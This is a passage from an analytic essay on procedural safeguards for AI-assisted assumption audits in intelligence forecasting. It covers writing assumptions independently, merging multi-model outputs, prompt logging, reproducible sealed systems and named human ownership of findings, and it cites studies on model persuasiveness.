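The simplest safeguard is a short audit. Limiting the length and speed of the AI's responses is the only measure with direct experimental evidence of removing its advantage in persuasion, although it would weaken good objections as well as bad ones. An office could ask for the three assumptions that would change the forecast most, with a source for each factual claim. The model may choose the wrong three, so somebody should keep the longer list for reference.

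Asking people to list their assumptions before they see the AI's list should help keep the AI from framing the question for them. If everyone starts from audit B, nobody may think of the wages, but five analysts writing separately have five chances to notice them. Klein's rule that everyone writes alone first supports this order, though nobody seems to have tested it with an AI auditor. In Ming's pilot study, the nine people who used a model to check a guess they had already made did very badly. People may defend whatever they write down first, so it seems safer to have the model look for assumptions missing from their list than to ask it whether the list is good.

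Using several models helps only a little, because they make many of the same mistakes. They also differ in how persuasive they are. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models in experiments with 19,145 people and found Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. If a group reads audits from three models, it may accept the most persuasive one even if another is right. The group could reduce this risk by merging the lists of assumptions and removing the models' explanations before anyone reads them.

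Logging prompts lets people investigate how a question was framed, but no experiment shows that logging improves judgments. A log would show that the analyst asked for "risks to the truce" rather than "assumptions behind the forecast", which might explain a gloomy list. It would not include the company's standing instructions. To get around this, Velez and colleagues suggest that outsiders send a chatbot the same prompts over time and watch for changes in its answers.

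A log is also of limited use if nobody can run the same model again. IARPA required REASON's developers to deliver their whole system as a sealed package that can't use outside services, which would let an agency rerun an old audit exactly. A record can also be misleading, as it was for the nine ACH users whose conclusions didn't match their own matrices. The log should therefore include each assumption the analyst dismissed and why.

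The evidence for giving each objection a named human owner is the most interesting, but all of it is indirect. In Lee's larger experiment, one senior ignored the AI's comments because they came from an AI, and Nemeth's experiments suggest that people reconsider more when the objector sincerely disagrees. An analyst who takes over an AI's objection because a manager assigned it may be no more convincing than an ordinary devil's advocate. A volunteer would be better, if anyone finds the objection plausible.

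*From Battlefield to Boardroom* (Janssen, 2026) gives the most detailed version of this safeguard, in a proposal for company boards that have to approve large AI projects. Each assumption goes into a register with the evidence for it, a grade such as "tested", "asserted" or "contradicted", a condition that would prove it false, and an owner who answers for the evidence. Managers can't soften or delete findings, but they may correct factual errors in them. Janssen says nobody has tested the method yet and warns against reading the grades as probabilities.

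Under Janssen's rules, a review is compromised if the plan's author can narrow the review's scope. Most AI-run audits would fail that test, since the analyst who made the forecast also writes the prompt and decides which parts of the answer to pass on. An office could have a colleague write the prompt instead, which would take a few minutes.

Official rules could settle who is responsible for the result. In 2024, McMahon called for an update to ICD 203 that makes clear who owns an analysis when AI has contributed to it. In the ceasefire case, ownership would mean naming one analyst beside the assumption "the foreign state pays the fighters' wages in all six months" and giving that analyst a deadline for checking the budget.
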